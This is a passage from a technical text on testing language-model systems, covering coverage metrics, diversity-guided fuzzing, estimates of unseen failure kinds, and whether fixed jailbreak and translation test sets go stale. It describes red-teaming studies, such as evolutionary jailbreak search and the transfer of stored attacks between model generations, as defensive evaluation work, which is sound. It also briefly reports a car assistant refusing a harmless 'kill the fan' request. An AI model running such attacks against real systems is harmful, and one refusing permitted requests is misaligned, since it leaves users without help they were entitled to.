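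Covering smaller combinations of features requires fewer tests. Covering every combination of values for every group of four of the eight features takes at least 5⁴, or 625, tests, because each group has that many combinations. In practice the number is somewhat higher, but 625 tests take only 52 minutes. However, these tests may miss a failure that requires five particular values at once.

### Internal activations

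Instead of describing the input, a tester with access to the weights can record what happens inside the network. A neuron is a unit that computes one number for each input, and the tester calls it active if that number exceeds a threshold t. For a test set T:

neuron coverage = share of neurons that exceed t for at least one input in T

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this measure to replace code coverage for image classifiers and similar networks. It reports that all 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits together activated only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets leave much of a network untested.

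Critics soon found that a high score could be easy to get. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100 per cent coverage, and adds that unusual behaviour still turned up after coverage was complete. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since the score depends on the network and the tester's choice of t. But a score that can nearly reach its maximum after 25 inputs is a poor guide to when to stop testing.

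Researchers then proposed stricter versions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes two of them. One divides each neuron's range on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. The other counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer at least once. A stricter count isn't necessarily more useful, though, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited link between the two.

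Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five coverage measures on four language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They ruled out several others as too slow, partly because those measures need activations for all the training data. Storing the activations for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

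They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 more of one type. A good measure, in their view, should rise little for paraphrases of queries already in the set and a lot for jailbreak prompts. These are the average increases in the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text:

| Measure | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 jailbreak prompts |
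|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Neurons among the ten most active in a layer | 8% | 11% | 17% |
| Patterns of the most active neurons | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Clusters of activations | 24% | 23% | 46% |
| Distribution of activations | 3% | 2% | 44% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all five measures can recognise attacks and that the first two are the most reliable across models. The third measure doesn't fit that conclusion in these layers. Adding 500 queries to 1,500 makes the set a third larger, so a 33 per cent increase means nearly every query produced a new pattern, whether it was an attack or a paraphrase.

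The rise for jailbreak prompts may also have little to do with failure. Two of the models had no safety training, so a jailbreak had no refusals to overcome. On one of them, Pythia 12B, neuron coverage still rose by 24 per cent for jailbreak prompts and only 8 per cent for plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because jailbreak prompts often use unusual templates and instructions. They also measured coverage at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They did not test harmless requests in the same templates as a control. If those raised coverage as much, the measure would be detecting unusual prompts rather than bad answers.

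These measures could even be harmful when the tester is looking for unstable answers. Zhou and colleagues treat a paraphrase as a redundant test and propose using coverage to filter it out. But a tester of the translation assistant wants to find paraphrases that turn a permission into an obligation, so a filter that works as intended would remove many of the most useful tests.

They also tried neuron coverage as a feedback signal on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and after each round the search continued with the rewrite that had raised coverage most. The counts of successful prompts were 6, 11, 19, 24 and 32 with coverage, and 2, 2, 6, 9 and 12 with random choice. These results are encouraging, but coverage can't have caused the gap in the first round, because neither method had chosen anything yet. With only five starting prompts, luck could explain some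 of the later gap too.

Activations contain useful information. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the number of active neurons in each part of the model, and it separated ordinary queries from jailbreak prompts with about 94 per cent accuracy. But the classifier learned from labelled examples which patterns mattered, whereas a coverage percentage gives equal weight to every newly active neuron.

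### Spread in an embedding space

A tester without the weights can instead run the inputs through an embedding model and check how far apart their vectors are. The distance from a new input x to a set A of earlier inputs is the distance to its nearest neighbour:

distance(x, A) = the smallest distance between x and any t in A

This works with any system that accepts text, and it needs no list of features. But the space of possible inputs has no defined boundary, so a tester can compare the spread of two sets but can't say that either is complete. Distance also depends on which differences the embedding model captures. Two requests for different restaurants can be far apart even if they trigger the same bug, while two clauses that differ only in "may" and "must" can have almost identical embeddings.

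Sorokin and colleagues built this kind of distance into *STELLAR*'s genetic search. Their new version, STELLAR-D, keeps the same cycle and makes three additions:

1. It keeps an archive of failures, and adds a new one if its distance from every failure already there is more than 0.2.
2. It scores each test for its distance from the archive as well as for the quality of the answer.
3. It periodically replaces some of the least promising tests, none of which failed, with new ones from the feature space.

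The distance score lowers the priority of inputs that repeat an old failure. If the archive already contains a request for an Italian bar, a reworded request for the same bar may still produce a bad answer, but its distance score will be low. A failing request for a car park would score higher and be more likely to become a parent.

STELLAR-D chooses the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS, the greedy version, draws several candidates for each place and inserts the one farthest from the archive. A candidate's distance from the archive is its distance from the nearest failure in it. Suppose the archive holds two failures. A candidate that is 0.7 from the first and 0.1 from the second has a distance of 0.1. Another that is 0.4 from the first and 0.5 from the second has a distance of 0.4, so the greedy version chooses it. Because the distance compares sentences, a model has to write out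 every candidate, but the system under test only has to answer the one inserted.

Sorokin and colleagues tested five systems: language models answering unsafe requests, two navigation assistants and two car-control assistants. BMW supplied one assistant of each type, and the others were open-source. The car-control assistants change settings such as windows, lights and seat heating. A program compares the final settings with the requested ones and checks that nothing else has changed.

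Using different underlying models gave 18 configurations. Each method had six two-hour runs on each configuration. Sorokin and colleagues report over one million tests in total, but about 900 tests per run over the 48 days of running time they report would give roughly half a million.

These are the average numbers of failures per run on four of the systems:

| System | Original *STELLAR* search | STELLAR-D (random replacement) | STELLAR-DS (greedy replacement) | Random sampling |
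|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 89 | 91 | 50 |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 143 | 147 | 125 |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 56 | 50 | 25 |

On these systems, the searches found between a quarter and a half fewer failures when they rewarded distance, but still more than random sampling did. On BMW's car-control assistant, the diversified searches had no real advantage, averaging 149 and 147 failures compared with 144 for random sampling.

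Sorokin and colleagues report no significant difference between the original and diversified searches on unsafe requests. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for DeepSeek-V2, where the original search averaged 412 failures and the diversified search, STELLAR-D, averaged 230. Runs of the same method differed by much less than that.

### Kinds of failure

The most useful count for a developer is probably the number of different causes of failure. If a loop finds 100 clauses in which "may" becomes "must", one fix might deal with all of them. Eight failures with five different causes would give the developer more to work on.

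Sorokin and colleagues counted kinds by grouping similar failures, as in the first *STELLAR* study, and compared both the inputs and the responses. Each method reached this share of the groups:

| System | Original *STELLAR* search | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
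| Car control, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

The greedy version reached more kinds than the original search on every system. It also spread its failures more evenly among the kinds, averaging 89 out of 100 on a measure of evenness, compared with 85 for the original search. Full ASTRAL applies only to unsafe requests, where it reached 48 per cent of the kinds, the lowest share of any method.

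But random sampling, which does not reward distance, matched the greedy version on average. Choosing replacements by distance rather than at random raised average coverage by only one point, and lowered it by two points on unsafe requests. The evidence that embedding distance leads to new kinds of failure is therefore weak. The main benefit of diversification was that it recovered most of the variety the original search had lost, while still finding more failures than random sampling on most systems.

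These percentages don't show how many kinds of failure each method found in total. To make the comparison fair, Sorokin and colleagues sampled the same number of failures from each method, equal to the fewest that any method had found. A sample can miss kinds that the full search found. If a search finds 200 failures and two of them belong to a rare kind, a random sample of 50 will contain neither about 56 per cent of the time. The original search usually found the most failures, so it loses the most from this sampling, and it could have found as many kinds in total as any other method.

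Grouping failures by their embeddings may also favour the diversified searches, which are rewarded for spreading failures out in an embedding space. Failures with the same cause but different subjects can then count as several kinds.

The number of failure types depends on how the failures are grouped. A BMW expert reviewed 20 tests from each group of car-control failures and recommended merging related groups, which left six types. In the most common type, the assistant ignored part of a request. In another, it changed settings the driver hadn't mentioned. In the rarest, it refused unnecessarily. For example, when a driver asked it to "kill the fan", it said it couldn't answer, probably because it took the slang for something malicious. The expert considered all six types realistic. Counting how many of these types each method found would measure variety better than counting groups of similar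 text, but the paper doesn't include that count.

Even so, the results suggest that an adaptive loop does not always cover more than a fixed set. Random sampling ignores the system's responses, so a tester could write all of its inputs in advance as a fixed adversarial set. On unsafe requests, such a set would have reached 65 per cent of the kinds, compared with 50 per cent for the original guided search at the same number of failures. A loop rewarded only for failures is not rewarded for leaving an area where it keeps finding them. However, a fixed set has this advantage only if its inputs are spread over many features, which a thousand similar jailbreaks would not be.

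The list of failure kinds includes only those that at least one method has found, so a tester who reaches 100 per cent may still have missed others. To decide when to stop, the tester has to estimate what remains unseen.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and none fails. If each test has a probability p of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

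(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, so an assistant that translates 10,000 clauses a day could get about 30 of them wrong.

The bound applies only to the kind of input that the tester sampled. If all 1,000 clauses come from residential leases, the result gives no information about shipping contracts. If a fifth of customers' clauses come from shipping contracts and the assistant gets them all wrong, the overall failure rate is at least 20 per cent. Random sampling from a feature grid causes a similar problem because it tests rare combinations as often as common ones, so the bound applies to the grid's mix of requests rather than the users' mix.

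The tests also have to be independent, which mutated inputs usually aren't. A thousand variants of ten seeds may behave more like ten tests than a thousand. If failures depend mostly on the seed, finding none across ten seeds only shows that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

Full coverage of a grid gives equally weak assurance about individual cells. If ASTRAL's 1,260 prompts all passed, the average failure rate over the grid would probably be below 0.24 per cent. But each cell has only three prompts, so the rate in any one cell could be as high as 63 per cent.

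If the oracle catches only 90 per cent of failures, a run of 1,000 tests without an alarm is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.33 per cent, rather than 0.3 per cent.

### Estimating what the tests haven't found

Once some tests have failed, the tester can also ask how likely the next test is to show a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

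Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of tests run. This works because any one of the n tests can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have shown a new kind only if no other test had shown the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate into fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. A test input is like a captured insect, and the behaviour it triggers is like the insect's species. For AFL, Böhme defines the species as the path the input takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes.

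Böhme ran AFL for a week on a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance of a new path on the next input was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path roughly every 96 seconds. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and a new path was expected about every 15 minutes. AFL's display gave the opposite impression because it showed the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours. Someone who judged by that time would have stopped too early or carried on too long.

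The estimate also gives an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the risk that a bug remains when the fuzzer has found none. AFL never crashed the library in that week, but a crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than the chance that it reveals any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that companies that certify software could require this figure to be below a set threshold. The guarantee covers attackers whose resources and fuzzers are no better than the assessor's. A more capable attacker might search places that the assessor's fuzzer never reaches.

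This argument is harder to apply to a language model because harmless runs have no obvious equivalent of a path. If the tester sorts only the failures into kinds and there are no failures yet, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, even after only five tests. The 3/n bound is safer in that case.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 clauses at random from the contracts that customers send to the translation assistant. A person confirms 30 failures and sorts them into seven kinds:

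| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Permission becomes an obligation | 14 |
| Part of the clause missing | 7 |
| Wrong notice period | 4 |
| Landlord and tenant swapped | 2 |
| Wrong currency | 1 |
| "Not" left out | 1 |
| Clause left in German | 1 |

Three kinds appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next clause shows a new kind is about 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent, which is one new kind for every 667 tests. This estimate is rough, because the count could easily have been one or eight, which would give 0.05 or 0.4 per cent.

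Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, using those seen once and those seen twice. The formula that Böhme uses, called Chao1, is:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here S is the number of kinds found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In this example the estimated total is 7 + 9/2 = 11.5, so the tester has probably found around 60 per cent of the kinds. This is little more than an educated guess, because only one kind has been seen twice.

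Whether to continue testing depends on how useful it would be to find another kind of failure. Another 2,000 tests should find up to three more kinds, and probably fewer, because new kinds become rarer as testing goes on. That seems worthwhile for a product that translates leases. If the estimate had fallen to one new kind per 20,000 tests, it might be more useful to test another type of contract instead.

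The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. Counting every failure as its own kind would make f₁ 30 and raise the estimate to 1.5 per cent, while counting them all as "mistranslation" would lower it to zero. The tester should therefore define the kinds before seeing the results, or at least write down a rule for separating them.

False alarms are especially damaging here, because an odd mistake by the judge looks like a new kind of failure seen once. If the "wrong currency" case were a false alarm, the estimate would fall by a third. A person can recheck all three of the failures seen only once in a few minutes.

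### Why a fuzzing loop distorts the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the next test comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A fuzzing loop breaks that assumption because it uses each result to choose what to run next. Statisticians call the resulting error adaptive bias.

Suppose the tester gives the three rarest failures to a loop, which runs 500 variants of each. The loop finds dozens more cases of all three but no new kinds. No kind has now appeared exactly once, so the formula gives 0/3,500, or zero. The estimate fell because the loop repeated the rare failures, and the formula relies on kinds seen only once to estimate how likely unseen kinds are. The assistant hasn't changed, so the next customer's clause is as likely to reveal a new kind of failure as it was before.

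A loop can also make new discoveries more likely than its history suggests if it finds a seed that leads to a new area. In Böhme's data, for example, AFL had covered 70.5 per cent of the image library's code after 10 minutes, and a related formula predicted 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes. Actual coverage was 83.3 per cent, and Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling.

The estimate of the total number of paths was wrong in the other direction. From the counts at 12 hours, Chao1 gives a total of about 6,370, of which AFL had found 78 per cent. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, AFL had already found 91 per cent of the paths at 12 hours.

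Böhme still considers the estimates useful for AFL. Over six programs and a combined eight months of fuzzing, he found that their errors were reasonably small and shrank as testing went on. Language-model testers can't count on the same improvement, because they will usually have to stop while the loop is still in its early, unpredictable phase. At its average speed, AFL had run nearly 900,000 inputs by the time of the poor prediction at 10 minutes, and few testers can afford that many calls to a language model.

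The simplest solution is for the tester to use the loop only to find failures, and to estimate the remaining risk from a random sample of realistic inputs, drawn without feedback. In the worked example, the original 2,000 clauses still give an estimate of 0.15 per cent, whatever the loop finds afterwards. But the estimate applies only to the version of the assistant that the tester ran. If the developer fixes the seven kinds of failure, the fix may introduce others, so a new estimate needs another 2,000 queries on the new version.

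## Do fixed adversarial datasets go out of date, and does fuzzing avoid it?

A new version of the translation assistant needs new test results, but it doesn't necessarily need new test inputs. The tester could rerun the clauses from the previous release. How much the results mean then depends on what has changed since someone collected those clauses. There are four main possibilities:

| What has changed | What happens to the score | How to check |
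|---|---|---|
| The test items are now in the model's training data | Fewer failures on the set, but not on new items of the same kind | Write new items and compare |
| The developer has repaired the listed cases | Fewer failures on the set and on close copies of its items | Test other wordings of the same problem |
| The model behaves differently | Different items fail, and the total can rise, fall or stay the same | Compare the results item by item |
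| Users send different inputs | No change, even if users see more failures | Test a fresh sample of users' inputs |

A real improvement in the software also reduces the number of failures, so a drop doesn't by itself show that a dataset has gone out of date.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on internet text, which can include public test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this for 20 public benchmarks and four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked if it wasn't in the input but the model wrote it out word for word with its reference answer.

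Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent and 1 per cent. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models.

That adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model could have solved many of the leaked items anyway. The leak counts are probably too low, since a model can have memorised an item without reproducing it exactly. The same researchers also found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 per cent on 89 coding tasks to 68.0 per cent on slightly modified versions. Memorisation may explain some of that drop, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

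These benchmarks test ability, so a memorised answer gets full marks. A list of harmful requests contains no answers, and training on it alone wouldn't teach a model to refuse. The problem arises if the requests also appear in safety training, paired with refusals. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, reports that none of the prompts from its attack tests appeared in its safety-training data, although the data for one of the comparison methods covered some of the same topics. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases, discussions and synthetic versions of the items can remain. If so, changing a few words in a leaked seed may not stop a model from recognising it.

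Translation test sets do contain answers, in the form of reference translations. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added sentences from a clean test set to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Adding both the source sentences and their translations raised the larger model's BLEU score by up to 30 points out of 100. The effect was 2.5 times as large as on the smaller model. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations generally had a smaller and less consistent effect.

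On BASFuzz's scale from 0 to 1, 30 points is 0.3, which is more than its failure threshold of 0.2. A translation that should score 0.15 and fail could instead score 0.45 and pass.

### Old attacks on newer models

A fixed dataset can make a system look much safer than it is if developers repair the listed cases. In the earlier comparison by He and colleagues, for example, a classifier stopped most fixed injections but no more adaptive ones than an undefended model did. Old attacks rerun on newer models give less consistent results.

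*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested eight models on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models gave safe answers to 100, 95 and 99 per cent of the plain requests. With known jailbreak attacks added, the figures were 79, 35 and 76 per cent. The attacks showed a steep drop in the second generation and a recovery in the third, which the plain requests barely showed. Llama 2, one of the oldest models in the test, also scored 99.8 per cent on the plain requests, so the list seems to have been too easy from the start rather than to have become too easy with age.

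*PandaGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3 can be less safe than Qwen2.5, although the AdvBench results suggest the opposite. It finds no consistent improvement over time. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found a clearer trend, with attacks generally succeeding less often on newer models, especially within a family. Some methods also did much worse than their original papers had reported, because *JailMeter* doesn't count an answer as a success if it sounds willing but doesn't provide what the attacker asked for. An old attack can therefore seem to have stopped working when only the grading has changed.

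A study of four generations of Google's Gemma models allows a closer comparison. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran 400 plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark on each model. An evolutionary search then developed attacks against each model separately, starting from the same requests. It kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. These are the shares that produced harmful answers:

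| Inputs | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks developed against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

The first row of the table shows the same rise at Gemma 3 with fixed requests, although Mitra concludes that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. The fixed requests also provide stronger statistical evidence than the search. About 45 of the 400 succeeded on Gemma 3 and 21 on Gemma 2, a difference that chance would produce about 0.2 per cent of the time. The search had only three runs per model, too few for the standard comparison test to give a figure below 10 per cent. Its results also varied widely, with success rates from 9.7 to 30.6 per cent across the three runs on Gemma 2.

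Robustness can also improve and then decline across releases that are close together. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that Fable 5.1 then lost most of the gain.

### How well do stored failures transfer?

BASFuzz provides a direct test of what happens to a loop's results when someone freezes them. Xiao and colleagues took inputs that had caused failures on Phi-4 and ran them unchanged on Llama 3 70B, then did the reverse. The table also gives the success rate of a new search on each model:

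| Source language | Phi-4 failures rerun on Llama 3 | New search on Llama 3 | Llama 3 failures rerun on Phi-4 | New search on Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 90.0% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| German | 83.9% | 90.3% | 50.7% | 72.7% |
| Russian | 87.4% | 89.1% | 49.1% | 69.9% |

Stored inputs kept much of their effectiveness when transferred between Llama 3 and Phi-4 in either direction, but they did considerably worse on Phi-4, the newer model. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's older design and Phi-4's better training. However, Llama 3 was also easier to break with a new search, so part of the difference would appear regardless of the models' ages.

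One way to allow for this is to count failures per 1,000 seeds, assuming that the transfer rates cover only inputs that had already failed on the first model. For German, a search on Phi-4 would produce about 727 failing inputs, of which 610 would also fail on Llama 3. A new search on Llama 3 would produce 903, so reusing the stored inputs would give 67 per cent as many failures. In the other direction, 458 of Llama 3's 903 failing inputs would also fail on Phi-4, which is 63 per cent of the 727 that a new search would produce.

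Averaged over the three languages, stored inputs would find about 70 per cent as many failures as a new search on Llama 3, and 69 per cent as many on Phi-4. By this measure, there is almost no sign that the stored inputs are less useful on the newer model. Rerunning each one takes one query, far fewer than a new search.

Comparing two models can't separate the effect of age from other causes. Phi-4 and Llama 3 come from different companies, differ fivefold in size and came out in the same year. The transfer rates may also be too high, because seeds that cause failures before any mutation could be counted for both models.

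The Gemma models are a better test of the effect of age because they come from one developer, and stored attacks did far worse on them. Attacks developed against one generation succeeded on another only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time on Gemma 3 itself, but only 2.4 per cent of the time on Gemma 4. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time on Gemma 4, so the mutations had lost all their benefit.

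This loss seems more likely to have happened because the search found weaknesses peculiar to each model than because the attacks were old. Attacks developed against the three later generations succeeded only 4.7 to 7.9 per cent of the time on Gemma 1, the oldest. They should have worked well there if old attacks had failed on newer models because those models were safer.

### What a fuzzing loop keeps fixed

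Xiao and colleagues' argument that a fuzzing loop avoids leaked and outdated tests holds for the mutations but not for the seeds. BASFuzz's WMT16 sentences and reference translations have been public since 2016, so any of the five models could have been trained on them. The paper's discussion of threats to validity doesn't cover this possibility.

BASFuzz counts a failure only when the score falls below a fixed threshold, so a model's having memorised the reference translations would mostly hide failures. If Phi-4 had memorised more of WMT16 than Llama 3 had, that could also explain part of the difference in transfer. Sentences published after the models were trained would be safer seeds, but each would need a new reference translation.

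Jailbreak loops depend on fixed lists of forbidden requests. A loop can find new ways to ask for something on the list, but it never adds a new kind of harm. *STELLAR* criticises static datasets for contamination and incomplete coverage but measures neither, and its own search also relies on a fixed list of features. If drivers started asking for a type of venue that wasn't on the list, the search would never produce such a request.

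The judge is another fixed part, and changing it can be worse than keeping it. The first version of Mitra's study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revised version also requires the answer to be harmful. The old measure gave success rates two to three times as high as the new one for attacks on their original target, and 6 to 16 times as high for attacks replayed on other generations. A tester who tracks scores over several years should therefore keep the responses too, so that a new judge can grade them.

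### Comparing systems and releases

A fixed set gives every system the same inputs, which makes comparisons more precise as well as fairer. Suppose one release fails on 60 of 1,000 clauses and the next on 40. If the two releases ran on different random clauses, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If they ran on the same clauses and 30 failed on both, the second release corrected 30 failures and introduced 10. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time.

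A loop can't be this precise. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) add in *Jailbreak Distillation* that automated attacks often run with inconsistent amounts of computation, and that small changes in their settings can greatly change the success rate. Other researchers can also replicate a result on a fixed set without reproducing the search.

### Keeping failures as regression tests

A regression suite is a set of past failures that the tester reruns on every release to see whether any have returned. Before storing a failure, the tester should minimise it by undoing the mutations one at a time and keeping only those needed to reproduce it. For example, a variant might change "in Fällen" to "unter Bedingungen" and also replace a noun. If the permission still becomes an obligation with the original noun, the tester can restore that noun. Fewer changes make the cause easier to find and make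 it less likely that the mutations altered the meaning.

Stored failures can also disappear without anyone fixing anything. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, point out that many models' chat templates insert today's date into the system prompt, so an unchanged test can send a different prompt every day. They reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. With the same date, the model repeated its original response to every prompt.

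They then changed only the date, trying eight others between 2024 and 2026. Depending on the date, between 15 and 32 per cent of the attacks stopped working. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5 per cent failed on all of them. If a quarter of the attacks in a regression suite stopped working overnight, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the new date for a repair.

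Changing the date affects the total score less on ordinary benchmarks. Across six models and four benchmarks, typically 6.6 per cent of items switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only about 2 points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. They can't cancel out in a regression suite, because every item is there because it failed, so any disturbance can only reduce the number of failures.

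None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues audited holds the date constant by default, so the tester has to set and record it. Using one date makes releases comparable, but customers will use the assistant on other dates. Testing apparent repairs on several dates shows whether they hold beyond the chosen one, and takes little extra work.

Random variation between runs causes the same problem. The reworded clause in the earlier example failed in 8 of 20 runs, or 40 per cent. If 50 stored test cases each still fail at that rate, a single run of the suite will show about 20 failures and 30 apparent repairs. With six runs per test case, the chance that an unrepaired one passes every time is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent.

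### Renewing a benchmark

A benchmark can also stay fixed for each round of testing and change between rounds. Zhang and colleagues build one automatically:

1. They run existing attack methods against four small open models, starting from 200 HarmBench requests, and collect the resulting prompts.
2. They count how many of the four models each prompt breaks.
3. They keep the 500 prompts that break the most models.
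4. They run those 500 unchanged on every system they want to compare.

The selected prompts succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on average across ten other models, compared with 53.1 per cent for a random selection from the same pool. Prompts from WildJailbreaks, an existing fixed set, succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, and plain HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time. Choosing prompts that break several models evidently makes them more likely to work on others.

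On Gemma 3 12B, the selected prompts succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time, and 96.8 per cent when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any Gemma model. The stored attacks in Mitra's study succeeded on the same model only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent of the time. The two projects used different attacks and judges, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of selection. Zhang's results do show that frozen attacks can be effective on a model they weren't written for.

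A benchmark that breaks almost every model is less useful for ranking them. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals didn't overlap, which came to 71 per cent with the 500 most successful prompts and 87 per cent with WildJailbreaks. Choosing the best prompts for each harmful request in turn raised the 71 per cent to 84 per cent but lowered the average success rate to 73.3 per cent.

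They also built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first. The ten models ranked almost identically on both, with only 4 of the 45 pairs changing order (a rank correlation of 0.82). This is good evidence that a new edition can preserve a ranking, but not that it can fix a dataset that has gone out of date, because both editions date from the same time and use the same requests, attack methods and judge.

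Dynabench, a platform that Facebook launched in 2020, relied on people instead. They wrote questions that the current model got wrong, other people checked the answers, and the questions were used in the next round of training and testing. Unlike an automated pipeline with fixed starting requests, people can think of problems that aren't on any list. But they are slow and expensive, and a question written to fool one model may be easy for another.

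### A release schedule

A team can combine fixed tests with a loop. Suppose the translation assistant has four releases a year and the team runs these tests on each, with invented sizes:

| Test | Inputs | Queries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 50 past failures, six runs each | 300 | Find old faults that have returned |
| Private fixed set | 1,000 clauses | 1,000 | Compare the release with the last one |
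| Fresh sample | 2,000 clauses from recent contracts | 2,000 | Estimate the current failure rate |
| Fuzzing loop | 100 recent clauses as seeds, up to 200 queries each | Up to 20,000 | Find new failures |

The regression suite and the private set should run first, because a bad result can stop a release before the team pays for the loop, which accounts for up to 86 per cent of the queries. A team that can't afford to run the loop four times a year could save it for releases that change the underlying model, and run the other three tests every time.

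Suppose the fuzzing loop finds 20 failures that a person confirms. The tester gives the developer 10 and holds back 10 of the same kinds. If the repaired assistant passes the first 10 but still fails the others, the developer has fixed only those examples, and the underlying fault remains. Once the assistant passes both groups, the tester can add all 20 to the regression suite.

The developer shouldn't see the private set. Keeping it private slows leaks but may not prevent them, since a team that calls a commercial model sends the clauses to its provider with every test. The team should replace the set from time to time and, when it does, test the same release on both the old and new editions. If that release fails on 1.5 per cent of the old edition and 2.5 per cent of the new one, the extra percentage point comes from the inputs, and the team shouldn't report it as a decline in the assistant.

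The fresh sample can detect a change in the contracts customers send, which a fixed set can't. Suppose the regression suite passes and failures on the private set stay at 15 in 1,000, but failures in the fresh sample rise from 30 to 60 in 2,000. The assistant probably hasn't got worse at the contracts it used to receive. If the new failures come mostly from shipping contracts, which customers have only recently started to send, those contracts should supply the seeds for the next loop and some of the clauses in the next private set.
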